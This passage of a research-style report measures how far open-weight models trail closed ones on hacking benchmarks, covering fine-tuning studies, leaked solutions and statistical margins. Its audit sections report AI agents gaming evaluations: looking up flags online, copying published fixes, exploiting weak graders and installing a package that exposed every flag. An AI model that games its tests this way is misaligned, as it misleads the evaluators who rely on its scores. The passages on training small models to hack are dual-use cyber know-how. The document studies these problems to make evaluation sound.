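After Cyber-Zero training, the model solved 37 more challenges, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. This narrowed its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 49 challenges to 12. The trained model also overtook DeepSeek-V3-0324, which had generated its training examples. CTF-Dojo achieved almost as much with about a twentieth of the examples, which suggests that a real attempt is more useful for training than a simulated one.

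The trained Qwen model is still either 6 or 10 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best closed model in the table, depending on which of Claude's two published scores is right. The CTF-Dojo paper reports 39.0%, but the Cyber-Zero paper reports 43.3%. The difference is 14 challenges, more than a third of the number of extra challenges the Qwen model solved after training.

The gains from Cyber-Zero training differ much more between benchmarks in relative terms than in points. On InterCode-CTF, the training raised the score from 65.9% to 82.4%, a gain of 16.5 points, or 25% in relative terms. On Cybench, it raised the score from 5.0% to 17.5%, a gain of 12.5 points, or 250%. Across all the challenges, the gain was 11.4 points, or 52%. Gaps between open-weight and closed models are measured in points, so only the gain in points can be subtracted from them.

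Much of the improvement looks like learning. Qwen3-32B's score rose almost linearly as the number of CTF-Dojo examples increased to 486, whereas the password-locked models mostly levelled off after a few examples. The 14-billion-parameter Cyber-Zero model scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF after training on a tenth of the available challenges, slightly less than with no training, and 73.6% after training on all of them.

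Another model that Zhuo and colleagues trained, SWE-agent-LM-7B, shows both effects. It is a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in software engineering. It went from solving none of the hacking challenges, because it failed to follow basic instructions, to solving 16.7% after Cyber-Zero training. Qwen2.5 without the software training went from 10.8% to 16.8%. So about 11 of SWE-agent-LM's 17 points probably came from recovering ability that the software training had hidden, and the other 6 from new learning. Judging by the rise from 0% alone would greatly overestimate how much the model learned.

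### Feyospace-v1

In the most recent of these studies, Li and colleagues, whose CyberGym chart appeared earlier, trained three Qwen models with 27 to 122 billion parameters on 164,269 examples, about 17 times as many as Cyber-Zero used. They also report large gains, averaging 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on a collection of CTF challenges.

The summary doesn't specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. One of the trained models, with 27 billion parameters, scored 63.2% on CyberGym. Assuming it gained the average amount, its score before training was about 39% if the gains are in percentage points and about 51% if they are relative.

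The training examples include solutions by stronger models, so training could have passed on skills that the smaller models lacked. Even so, the 63.2% is nearly 20 points below the score the same team reports for Kimi K3, which it did not train. Downloading Kimi K3 is a simpler way to get a strong hacking model than training a small one, for anyone who can afford to run it, so training is more useful to people who can only run small models.

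### A 40% gain that training didn't produce

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should measure how much an attacker could improve an agent with a fixed amount of computing. They note that this is also legally relevant, because SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, would have covered versions of a model that others had trained further, up to a set computing limit.

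The researchers limited themselves to 8 hours on one H100 processor, which cost less than $36. Within that limit, they improved the score of an agent running on the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by more than 40% on 36 InterCode-CTF challenges. The starting score was 58%, so the gain was at least 23 percentage points.

Most of that gain comes from comparing a score for one attempt (58% pass@1) with a score for several. In the most effective method, the model revised its own prompt after each failure, which left an average of 6.7 challenges unsolved after ten rounds. But ten attempts with the original prompt left only 7.0 unsolved, which is already a gain of 39%. A closed model would also solve more challenges in ten attempts than in one, so the result is weak evidence about the gap.

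Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other challenges. They write that the trained model consistently did better than the original, but the single-attempt results in their appendix don't support this. On average, the original model failed 16.2 of the 36 challenges, compared with 16.8 after five passes through the training examples and 16.6 after ten. These differences are too small to mean much, since another table in the paper lists 15.1 failures for the untrained model. After ten passes, the model was twice as likely to fail by repeating one command until it ran out of rounds.

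The study is therefore not evidence against OpenAI's finding that training adds little. The study's training run did not measurably improve results on single attempts, although training on 33 examples is a weak test. An improvement on single attempts would have mattered for attacks on live systems, where an attacker may get only one try.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Starting model | Training examples | Test | Gain |
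|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Own attempts at 264 challenges | Professional CTFs | Within the margin of error |
| Wei and colleagues (training only) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33 of its own solutions | 36 high-school CTFs | None |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 486 solutions to 274 challenges | 323 CTFs | 9.9 points |
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated solutions | 323 CTFs | 11.4 points |
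| Li and colleagues | Three Qwen models | 164,269 examples | CyberGym | 23.76%, type unclear |

Computing power doesn't explain the pattern, because OpenAI planned for a budget in the millions of dollars and still found almost no improvement. The number of challenges doesn't explain it either, because CTF-Dojo's examples cover 274 challenges and OpenAI's training set had 264. Training on solutions from another model may have helped Qwen3-32B, but OpenAI tried that with gpt-oss and saw little benefit.

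The starting models differ much more. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench without extra training. Qwen3-32B scored 5.0% before Cyber-Zero training and 17.5% after it. The set-ups differed, but the gap is so large that gpt-oss must have been far ahead. Qwen3-32B could still learn from examples how to carry out a long series of commands, a skill gpt-oss had practised extensively before release. Model size seems to matter less than this earlier training, since Cyber-Zero added 9 to 11 points to Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

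The difficulty of the tests probably explains some of the disagreement too. After Cyber-Zero training, Qwen3-32B solved 37 more challenges, 32 of them from the high-school and university benchmarks. OpenAI trained on challenges at those levels, so it couldn't use them to test the trained model. Only Cybench is close in difficulty to OpenAI's professional set, and Qwen3-32B went from solving 2 of its challenges to solving 7. Because Cybench has so few challenges, a rough 95% interval for the gain is −1 to 26 percentage points, so this result alone doesn't show that training helped. But all eight models that Zhuo and colleagues trained improved on Cybench, which makes a real gain on hard challenges likely.

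The studies also score success differently. OpenAI calculated the error margins on its CTF scores for success in at least one of 12 attempts, whereas Zhuo and colleagues counted a single attempt. If training raises a model's chance of solving a challenge from 30% to 50% per attempt, the single-attempt score rises by 20 points, but the 12-attempt score rises only from 98.6% to almost 100%. The effect reverses on very hard challenges, where an increase from 1% to 3% per attempt adds 2 points to the single-attempt score and 19 points to the 12-attempt score. OpenAI's scoring could therefore have hidden an improvement in reliability, but probably not a new ability to solve hard challenges.

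The gains that Li and colleagues report are harder to explain this way. Their starting models are newer than the others and probably had more agent training, yet still improved a good deal. If their results hold up, training on a much larger and more varied set of examples can improve even models that already work well as agents. OpenAI's results would not rule this out, because its training set was so small. However, the figures from Li and colleagues are the team's own.

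### When the comparison is fair

Comparing a trained open-weight model with a closed model as released makes sense if the aim is to find out what attackers could do, since they can usually train only the open-weight one. The comparison doesn't show how far the developers of open-weight models have caught up, because closed models might also improve with the same training. To measure that, experiments should train both models or neither.

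A comparison with unequal training can still support a conclusion if the training favours the model that loses. gpt-oss had training that o3 did not and still failed to beat o3, so o3's advantage was probably real. In Cyber-Zero, training brought Qwen3-32B to within 12 challenges of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many more challenges Claude would have solved after the same training.

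The trained Qwen model may also have benefited from a familiar scaffold. Its Cyber-Zero training examples follow the format of EnIGMA. The team tested every model in an improved version of that scaffold, but Claude had no such preparation for it.

The training data also needs to exclude the test challenges. Both Amazon studies removed material that overlapped with their own benchmarks, but their data may still overlap with other tests. CTF-Dojo takes its 658 challenges from pwn.college, apparently the same Arizona State University platform that supplied CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond. A model trained on CTF-Dojo could therefore have practised on some of CAISI's test challenges, and its score on that benchmark would be a poor measure of how it handles new ones.

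By a rough calculation, training could shorten the measured lag by nearly two months. Cyber-Zero raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 22.0% to 33.4%, which multiplied its odds of success by about 1.8. That equals 100 points on CAISI's scale, about what the best US models gain in that time. This estimate is probably too high for a strong open-weight model, because Qwen3-32B started from such a low level. None of these studies trained Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or the other open-weight models that determine the current lag. If those models have already had as much agent training as gpt-oss, a modest amount of extra hacking practice may shorten the lag by much less than two months.

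## Audits for leaked solutions and memorised challenges

When a CTF competition ends, players publish write-ups that explain how they solved each challenge and often include the flag. The answers to benchmarks that reuse old challenges are therefore scattered across blogs and code repositories. A model that already has the flag can score full marks without any hacking.

### Two ways for an answer to leak

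Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test tasks or their solutions. In solution lookup, an agent finds the answer during the test, either online or in a file left in the environment. CAISI points out that lookup is possible even on a benchmark that is newer than the model. Cutting off internet access blocks online lookup but doesn't remove what a model has memorised.

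Either problem can favour open-weight or closed models. Looking up solutions helps agents that search well, which would usually be those running the strongest closed models. It could also help an open-weight model if it is tested with internet access and the closed model is not. Training contamination could favour a closed model whose developer has collected more of the web, or an open-weight model that someone has tuned on public challenges. Cyber-Zero's training examples, for instance, came from write-ups. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* warns that agents trained and tested on challenges from the same competitions may gain from familiarity with the format, and calls for standard ways to separate training challenges from test challenges.

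Leaks affect the gap in the same way as the shortfalls described at the start, but with the opposite sign:

**measured gap = gap on unfamiliar tasks + (closed model's boost from leaks − open model's boost from leaks)**

Estimates of the gap in months have a further bias, because they match a new open-weight model with an older closed one. Write-ups published between the two models' training cutoffs could be in only the newer model's training data, which would make the lag look too short.

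### CAISI's search through its own transcripts

In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search for cheating in the records of its past agent tests, and staff checked every successful case the tool reported. On Cybench, they confirmed three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a task, and one in which o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up and searched it for text in the flag's format. CAISI found no such cases for the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. Agents had also found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a task's configuration file, and they didn't need internet access to find it.

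CAISI calls looking up flags or walkthroughs cheating, but its Cybench prompt didn't tell the models not to do it. A model that didn't look them up may have been worse at searching or may have interpreted the task differently.

The confirmed lookups are too few to explain a large gap. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three lookups could have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score with one attempt per task, and less than 1 point with ten attempts. GPT-5's lead over Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench was more than 33 points. However, CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, so its counts are minimums.

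Looking up solutions can affect scores far more when an agent has a search tool. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added one to the D-CIPHER scaffold and told the agent to begin each challenge with a search. On 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which draws on competitions held between 2017 and 2023, the average success rate of three closed models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or about 62 more successes in total. The logs contained 71 lookups, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly. Lookups could therefore account for the whole gain if most of them led to a solve.

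Newer models may also look up answers more often without such a prompt. In CAISI's software-engineering tests, o3 copied from a later version of the code on 2 of 498 tasks, and no other model did so successfully. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found the published fix online in 57% of 731 coding runs and reproduced it almost word for word. An AI auditor produced that figure, and answers to coding tasks may be easier to look up than answers to hacking tasks. Even so, CAISI's 2025 counts are a poor guide to how often current models look up answers.

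### Passing the test without using the flaw

CAISI also found agents exploiting weak graders. The grader in *CVE-Bench* (2025) checks whether an attack had a particular effect, such as making the server unresponsive. GPT-4o did this by sending the server an endless stream of random data, rather than by writing a request that would trap it in an endless loop, as the task intended. Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also passed tasks without using the intended flaw.

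Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent this, since CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was not public. It had only 15 tasks in the audit, so a loophole in one task could raise a model's score by up to 6.7 points. If CAISI used the same tasks to compare GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5's 15-point lead amounted to little more than two tasks.

### Keeping answers out of reach

CAISI makes several recommendations to other evaluators:

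- **Review the transcripts.** Several AI reviewers should check each one, with the intended solution to hand, and people should check what they flag.
- **Limit internet access.** CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites.
- **State the rules and enforce them.** Prompts should forbid looking up solutions, and evaluators should discard runs that break the rules or count them as failures.
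- **Protect the solutions.** Benchmark developers could share them only on request, which would help reviewers without putting the answers online.
- **Agree on conditions for each benchmark.** CAISI learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline while it allowed internet access.

CAISI doesn't block the internet completely in hacking tests because agents also use it legitimately, for example to read documentation or look up the factors of a large number.

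In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI blocked specific sites instead. They asked o3 to search for every website with a write-up or source code for their challenges, repeated the search several times, and blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except a few names that were common security terms. They saw no cheating with the browser.

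A blocklist fails if the search misses one site. It can also remove useful material, because one write-up is enough to block a whole site. This may be one reason browsing so rarely helped gpt-oss. A list of approved sites is safer, but answers can still leak. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, the agent installed a Python package made for NYU CTF Bench, which gave it access to every flag in the benchmark. Evaluators who let agents install software would need to block packages like this one.

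### Asking models for flags they shouldn't know

Testing for memorised solutions is harder because recall leaves no web request in the transcript. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that statistical contamination detectors assess whole benchmarks and can't show whether a model worked out a particular solution or recalled it.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises two checks tried with the EnIGMA scaffold. The first looked for runs in which the agent submitted the flag in a single step or without any analysis. The second tested models on challenges published after their training cutoffs. *Reveree* argues that the first check catches only blatant recall, and that newer challenges may be harder or easier than the old ones.

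The researchers tested recall directly by giving three closed models only the description of each challenge and asking for the flag. They used 27 reverse-engineering challenges from picoCTF, the high-school competition that InterCode-CTF draws its challenges from, and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. They then changed the names or reworded the descriptions of challenges each model had already solved, and ran the agents again.

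| Model | Complete picoCTF flags recalled (of 27) | Partial picoCTF flags recalled (of 27) | NYU score after renaming | NYU score after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 7 | −7.7 points | −7.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 7 | −30.0 points | −25.0 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 5 | −18.8 points | −12.5 points |

The two complete flags are good evidence of memorisation. CAISI's models often tried to guess Cybench flags and never succeeded, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The partial matches are less convincing, because a match of just four consecutive characters counted and many flags are disguised phrases about the challenge. On the NYU challenges, no model recalled a complete flag, and none had partial matches on more than 2 of the 61.

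The falls after renaming and rewording may have little to do with memory. Each model started at 100%, because Benkraouda and colleagues used only challenges that it had solved in a single earlier run. Some of those solves were lucky, so the score would probably have fallen even if nothing had changed. If a model solves challenge $i$ with probability $p_i$, the share of its first-round successes that it should solve again is about

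$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose a model always solves 20 challenges, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the rest. It would solve about 30 in the first run, but only 25 of those again in the second, a fall of 17 points. This would also explain why scores on the easier picoCTF challenges fell by no more than 5 points, even though those are the ones whose flags models could recall. A second run on the unaltered challenges would show how much of the fall was due to chance.

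### Rewriting the code

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, avoided this problem by running the original and altered versions of each challenge five times. They took 2 Cybench and 14 InterCode challenges written in Python and rewrote the code without changing the flaw or its solution. They tested nine models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2.1.

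| Version of the challenge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with renaming | 55.7% |
| Code compressed and disguised by an obfuscation program | 28.4% |

Renaming should have hurt models more if they had merely recognised familiar code. The sharp fall in performance on the heavily altered versions doesn't show memorisation either, because these versions require more work. Models made about twice as many tool calls when all four kinds of useless code were present, and 97.9% of all failed runs hit the 200,000-token limit.

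Results on the obfuscated versions also suggest that few of the original successes came from memorised flags. Honarvar and colleagues changed the code but kept the same flags. A model that had memorised a flag could still have submitted it, but most runs failed.

The open-weight models didn't fall far behind the closed ones when the code changed. Honarvar and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat another on the same version of a challenge, counting a tie as half a win. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 50.2%, Kimi K2 48.4% and MiniMax M2.1 46.5%. The closed models ranged from 39.5% for Mistral's Magistral Medium to 60.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. These results show little sign that open-weight models depended more on familiar code, though strong models could already solve these challenges.

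### Using newer challenges

Another approach is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. *CyberGym* did this for four models, each with more than 50 tasks after the cutoff, and reports that contamination had little effect. *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark of real software flaws, found no consistent advantage on older tasks for GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku, but it compared only 15 tasks from before each cutoff with 15 from after. With success rates around 20%, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 30 percentage points, so this test could have detected only a very large effect.

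The method also requires a known cutoff. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) couldn't classify tasks for the open-weight Kimi K2.5 because it found no cutoff from a primary source. Even for the models with known cutoffs, only three different vulnerabilities were recent enough, so the paper doesn't report separate success rates.

Live competitions avoid most of these difficulties because no write-ups exist yet. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five contests in 2025 through a single team account, which passed on only the first correct answer to each challenge to avoid distorting the scoreboard. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench.

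Lee and colleagues suspect contamination but acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of difficulty. Ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks CTF contests, suggest that the two sets were broadly similar in difficulty, but these ratings are a crude measure. When the researchers told two of the models not to use pre-trained knowledge about the challenges, solves on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. That fall could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

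All three models did roughly half as well or worse in the live contests, and their ranking stayed the same. If leaks inflated the NYU scores, they seem to have helped each model by a similar proportion. No open-weight model took part, so the experiment can't show whether leaks affect the gap between open-weight and closed models.

### What a lower private score means

An open-weight model can do well on public tests and badly on private ones because the private tests are harder, though critics often conclude that it trained on the public answers. In this invented example, neither model has seen any answers, and the closed model's odds of success are always five times the open model's, roughly GPT-5.5's advantage over DeepSeek V4-Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

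| Test (invented figures) | Closed model | Open model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy public test | 95% | 79% | 16 |
| Harder private test | 60% | 23% | 37 |
| Very hard private test | 10% | 2% | 8 |

The open model's score falls by 56 points between the first two tests, and the gap more than doubles, although the models' relative ability hasn't changed. On the hardest test, the gap shrinks because both models fail almost everything.

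Private tests may also require different skills. Long attacks are more common in private suites, and a model that is good at short puzzles can be bad at them. The private test's scaffold may also suit the model less well, especially if the developer tuned the model for the scaffolds that public benchmarks use.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's lower scores on CAISI's private tests are only weak evidence of contamination. In CAISI's results, the closed GPT-5.4 mini shows a similar pattern, scoring at least 90% on all three public mathematics tests but 41% on the private PortBench, where V4-Pro scored 44%. V4-Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from a public platform.

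Contamination is more plausible if a model's score falls much further than those of similarly able models when an evaluator replaces public tasks with new ones of the same type and difficulty. Evaluators could match difficulty by measuring how long people take to solve both sets. Contamination is also more plausible if the model solves the public tasks without doing any relevant analysis.

### How exposed the main tests are

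| Exposure | Tests | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public answers, with confirmed leaks | InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench, Cybench | Recalling or looking up the flag |
| Public challenges, with an unknown amount of leakage | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Earlier training on the same challenges |
| Known flaws in real software | CyberGym, CVE-Bench, SEC-bench, ExploitBench | Finding published reports, fixes or exploits |
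| Flaws patched after the models' stated cutoffs | Hacktron's Fider bugs | Lookup, which Hacktron prevented by testing offline |
| Private or purpose-built tasks | Irregular's suites, AISI's ranges | Leaks through hosts or earlier tests |
| Live competitions | CTFusion | Write-ups that appear before the run ends |

Public information about a real flaw doesn't always reveal the answer. The kernel benchmark asks agents to read data from a randomly chosen memory location, so they can't copy a result from an old exploit. When agents received published code that triggered the flaw, their success rate roughly tripled, from 7.5% to 22.8%, but more than three-quarters of attempts still failed.

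CTF-Archive-Diamond deserves particular caution because it is the only hacking test in CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro. The two tests that CAISI describes as held-out don't involve hacking. The training challenges in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* seem to come from the same public archive, but nobody has published how many of them are among CAISI's 285. Other developers could have trained on the archive too. If only DeepSeek did, V4-Pro's 32% is too high and the true hacking gap is wider than CAISI measured, whereas if only OpenAI did, the true gap is narrower.

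## How to run a fair matched comparison

None of the comparisons described so far controls for the scaffold, tuning, budget, hosting and leaked answers all at once. An evaluator could do this with existing methods, but it would be expensive because every added condition multiplies the number of runs. Hacking tests also often have too few tasks to distinguish a small gap from chance, even under perfectly matched conditions.

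### The protocol

1. Decide which gap to measure, and write down the plan before testing. The gap can mean the difference under identical conditions, the difference between the models' ceilings, or the difference for a particular kind of user. Only the last two could justify giving the open-weight model extra training. The plan should also name the main result, the budgets and the grounds for discarding a run. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering such plans and reporting the results. Plans often change, and Starace ended up switching off the models' reasoning to save money, but listed this and other departures so that readers could judge them.

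2. Run every model in a shared scaffold and in its native one, which here means the scaffold that suits it best in trial runs. This need not be the one its developer sells. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 4.5 did better in a plain ReAct loop and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

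3. Verify the hosting before spending effort on tuning. For an open-weight model, this means running public tasks on the developer's service and on the chosen host, and including long tasks with many tool calls.

4. Give each model the same tuning effort on separate development tasks, then freeze the settings. Effort can mean staff hours, trial runs or money, as long as the limit is the same for every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on a second set and reporting results only from a third. It describes tuning on the final test tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

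5. Use held-out tasks for the final test. Few evaluators can write enough of their own, so shared private tests would help. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, but it is starting with models that process images and text, not with hacking agents.

6. Record the tokens, attempts and money that each run uses, and plot the scores against all three. One set of long runs can supply most of the token curve. METR does this by counting every run that was unfinished at a given number of tokens as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still rising at the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the result barely changed. A curve made this way may differ from a real test with a lower limit if the agents know their budget, because they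 can pace themselves.

7. Read the transcripts for solution lookup, tool errors and refusals. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, for example, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing no case at all. An automatic search of every transcript, like the one CAISI made of its past tests, reduces this risk. METR also looked closely at tasks on which a model did much worse in one scaffold than in another, and discovered that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. The rules for repeating a run should be the same for every model. Starace's software repeated runs that had crashed but never runs that had produced a wrong answer.

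8. Publish the settings and logs. The Network's list includes the model version, host, code version, prompts, scoring rules and whether safeguards were on. It also asks for the settings that the evaluator tried and dropped, which would show whether one model received more tuning than another. For private tasks, an evaluator can publish the settings and share the full logs only with trusted reviewers.

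### A crossed example

Suppose that an evaluator follows these steps with one closed and one open-weight model and gets the following scores.

| Scaffold (invented scores) | Closed model | Open model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| Shared | 55% | 47% | 8 |
| Gain from the native scaffold | 7 | 3 | 4 |

There are two legitimate ways to measure the gap. It is 12 points if each model runs in the scaffold that suits it best, and 8 points if both run in the shared one. The 4-point difference is due to scaffold fit, since the closed model gains 7 points from its native scaffold and the open model gains only 3.

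Scaffold fit can arise because each native scaffold suits its model's strengths, or it may simply be that the closed model's native scaffold is better than the open model's. Running the open model in the closed model's scaffold would help distinguish these explanations. If it scored 54% there, it would gain the same 7 points as the closed model, the gap would return to 8 points, and the evaluator would have found a better scaffold for the open model. If it scored only 45%, the original choice of scaffold was right.

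Sometimes a native scaffold brings no measurable benefit. When METR repeatedly resampled its test results, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. These were not hacking tests, and both models are closed.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose that two models each solve about half of 70 tasks, with one attempt per task. If the results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

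$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{70}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{70}} \approx 0.17$$

or about 17 points. In such a test, even the 12-point gap in the example could easily be chance.

Comparing the models task by task narrows the margin, because shared differences in difficulty cancel out, and repeated attempts narrow it further. With $N$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{D + (W_C + W_O)/k}{N}$$

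where $D$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task, and $W_C$ and $W_O$ measure how much the closed and open models' results vary when they repeat the same task.

The table applies this to 70 tasks. It assumes that half of the variance in single-attempt results comes from differences between tasks and half from luck, and that the models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks.

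| Attempts per task | Margin if the evaluator ignores the pairing | Margin if the evaluator compares task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 points | 12.8 points |
| 5 | 12.8 points | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Unlimited | 11.7 points | 5.2 points |

With both methods and five attempts per task, the 8-point gap in the shared scaffold would be just outside the margin of error. Neither method alone would be enough. Pairing helps less if the two models succeed on quite different tasks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends publishing the correlation between models' scores along with their paired differences, so that readers can see how much the pairing helped.

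The 4-point scaffold effect is much harder to measure because it depends on four scores instead of two. Even if the effect were the same on every task, its margin of error with five attempts per task would be about 7 points. Reducing that to 4 points would take about 17 attempts per task in each of the four conditions, or nearly 4,800 runs. A normal test can therefore detect a large problem with scaffold fit but can't rule out a smaller one.

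Evaluators often overstate their precision by treating repeated attempts at a task as separate tasks. For example, five attempts at each of 70 tasks give 350 results. Treating these as independent gives a margin of error of 5.2 points on one model's score, but the correct margin under the same assumptions is 9.1. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing models, notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times the simple ones. Starace avoided the problem by resampling whole questions with all their attempts.

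The right margin of error also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of tasks and on the wider population of similar tasks. If the claim covers only the 70 tasks tested, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and the margin on the gap with five attempts falls from 7.4 points to 5.2. A claim that one model is better at hacking is about the wider population, so it needs the larger margin. Even that margin assumes that the 70 tasks are representative, and a set of old CTF challenges chosen for convenience may not be.

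### One success in ten

Long cyber ranges are expensive, so evaluators seldom run them more than about ten times per model. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with an assumption about which success rates were plausible beforehand. Assuming all rates were equally likely gives an interval of 2% to 41%, which is still wide because there were only ten runs.

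One of the best US models completed the range in six of ten runs, and Kimi K3 did so in one of ten. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the two models were equally good. The 7 successes could be distributed among the 20 runs in 77,520 ways. In 2,220 of these, or 2.9%, Kimi K3 would have at most one success. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When Kimi K3 is compared with the other leading model, which succeeded seven times, the p-value is about 0.02.

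The test was too small to establish a difference between the models from complete solves alone, so a p-value of 0.06 doesn't mean that they are equally good. If both models kept the same success rates over 20 runs each, the p-value would be about 0.002.

Partial credit provides more information from each run. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten CTF challenges. In preliminary tests, no agent captured a final flag, so counting only complete solves would have given every model a score of zero. The researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints taken from public write-ups, and the best model completed 35% on average. They used one language model to summarise each log and another to judge which checkpoints the agent had reached, after comparing the judge's decisions with people's.

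Checkpoints can bias the comparison against a more inventive model, because an agent that finds a route missing from the write-up may get too little credit. Evaluators should therefore fix the checkpoints in advance, allow for other routes and publish complete solves as well. They should also treat each run, rather than each step, as one observation, because an agent that fails at step 11 never gets to try step 12. Ten runs through a 32-step range therefore give ten observations.

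### From points to months

An error in the score becomes an error in the lag. If closed models gain 3 points a month, as in the invented example near the start, a gap of 12 points equals 4 months. With a margin of error of 7.4 points on the gap, the lag could be from 1.5 to 6.5 months.

The rate of progress is uncertain too. If $G$ is the gap, $r$ the monthly rate and $L = G/r$ the lag, and the errors in $G$ and $r$ are independent, their margins $m$ combine roughly as

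$$\frac{m_L}{L} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{m_G}{G}\right)^2+\left(\frac{m_r}{r}\right)^2}$$

With a margin of 1 point on the monthly rate, the lag is 4.0 ± 2.8 months in the native scaffolds and 2.7 ± 2.6 months in the shared one. The formula is only approximate when the margins are this large, but the sampling error it gives is about twice the 1.3-month difference between the scaffolds.

Matching an open-weight model with an older closed one avoids assuming a rate of progress, but chance can still change the match. Suppose closed models released 2, 4 and 6 months before the open model score 56%, 50% and 44%. If the open model scores 50%, it matches the middle one, which implies a lag of 4 months. But if each difference has a margin of error of 7.4 points, any of the three could be the true match, so the lag could be 2, 4 or 6 months.

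Resampling can include all of this uncertainty in the final figure. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, recalculates every model's score, and repeats the match or refits the trend. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives an interval for the lag. Each draw should use the same tasks for every model, because an unusually hard set would lower all their scores together. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro gives a 95% interval for each model's ability but none for the 8-month lag, which comes from trend lines through the best models' abilities.

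More runs make the measured gap more precise, but they don't remove a bias in the set-up. If the shared scaffold suits the closed model better, the measured gap will be wrong however many runs are done. Publishing a separate lag for each set-up, with its own interval, is therefore clearer than averaging the lags.

### What hierarchical models add

A hierarchical model treats attempts as part of tasks, and tasks as part of wider groups such as cryptography or web exploitation. It then moves each estimate based on little data towards the group's average, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple version, the estimated success rate on a task is

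$$w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}/k}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the observed success rate on that task over $k$ attempts and $\mu$ is the group's average.

If the two variances are equal and the average is 50%, a task solved in its only attempt gets an estimate of 75% instead of 100%, and a task solved in all five attempts gets 92%. This prevents a few lucky runs from looking like reliable skill.

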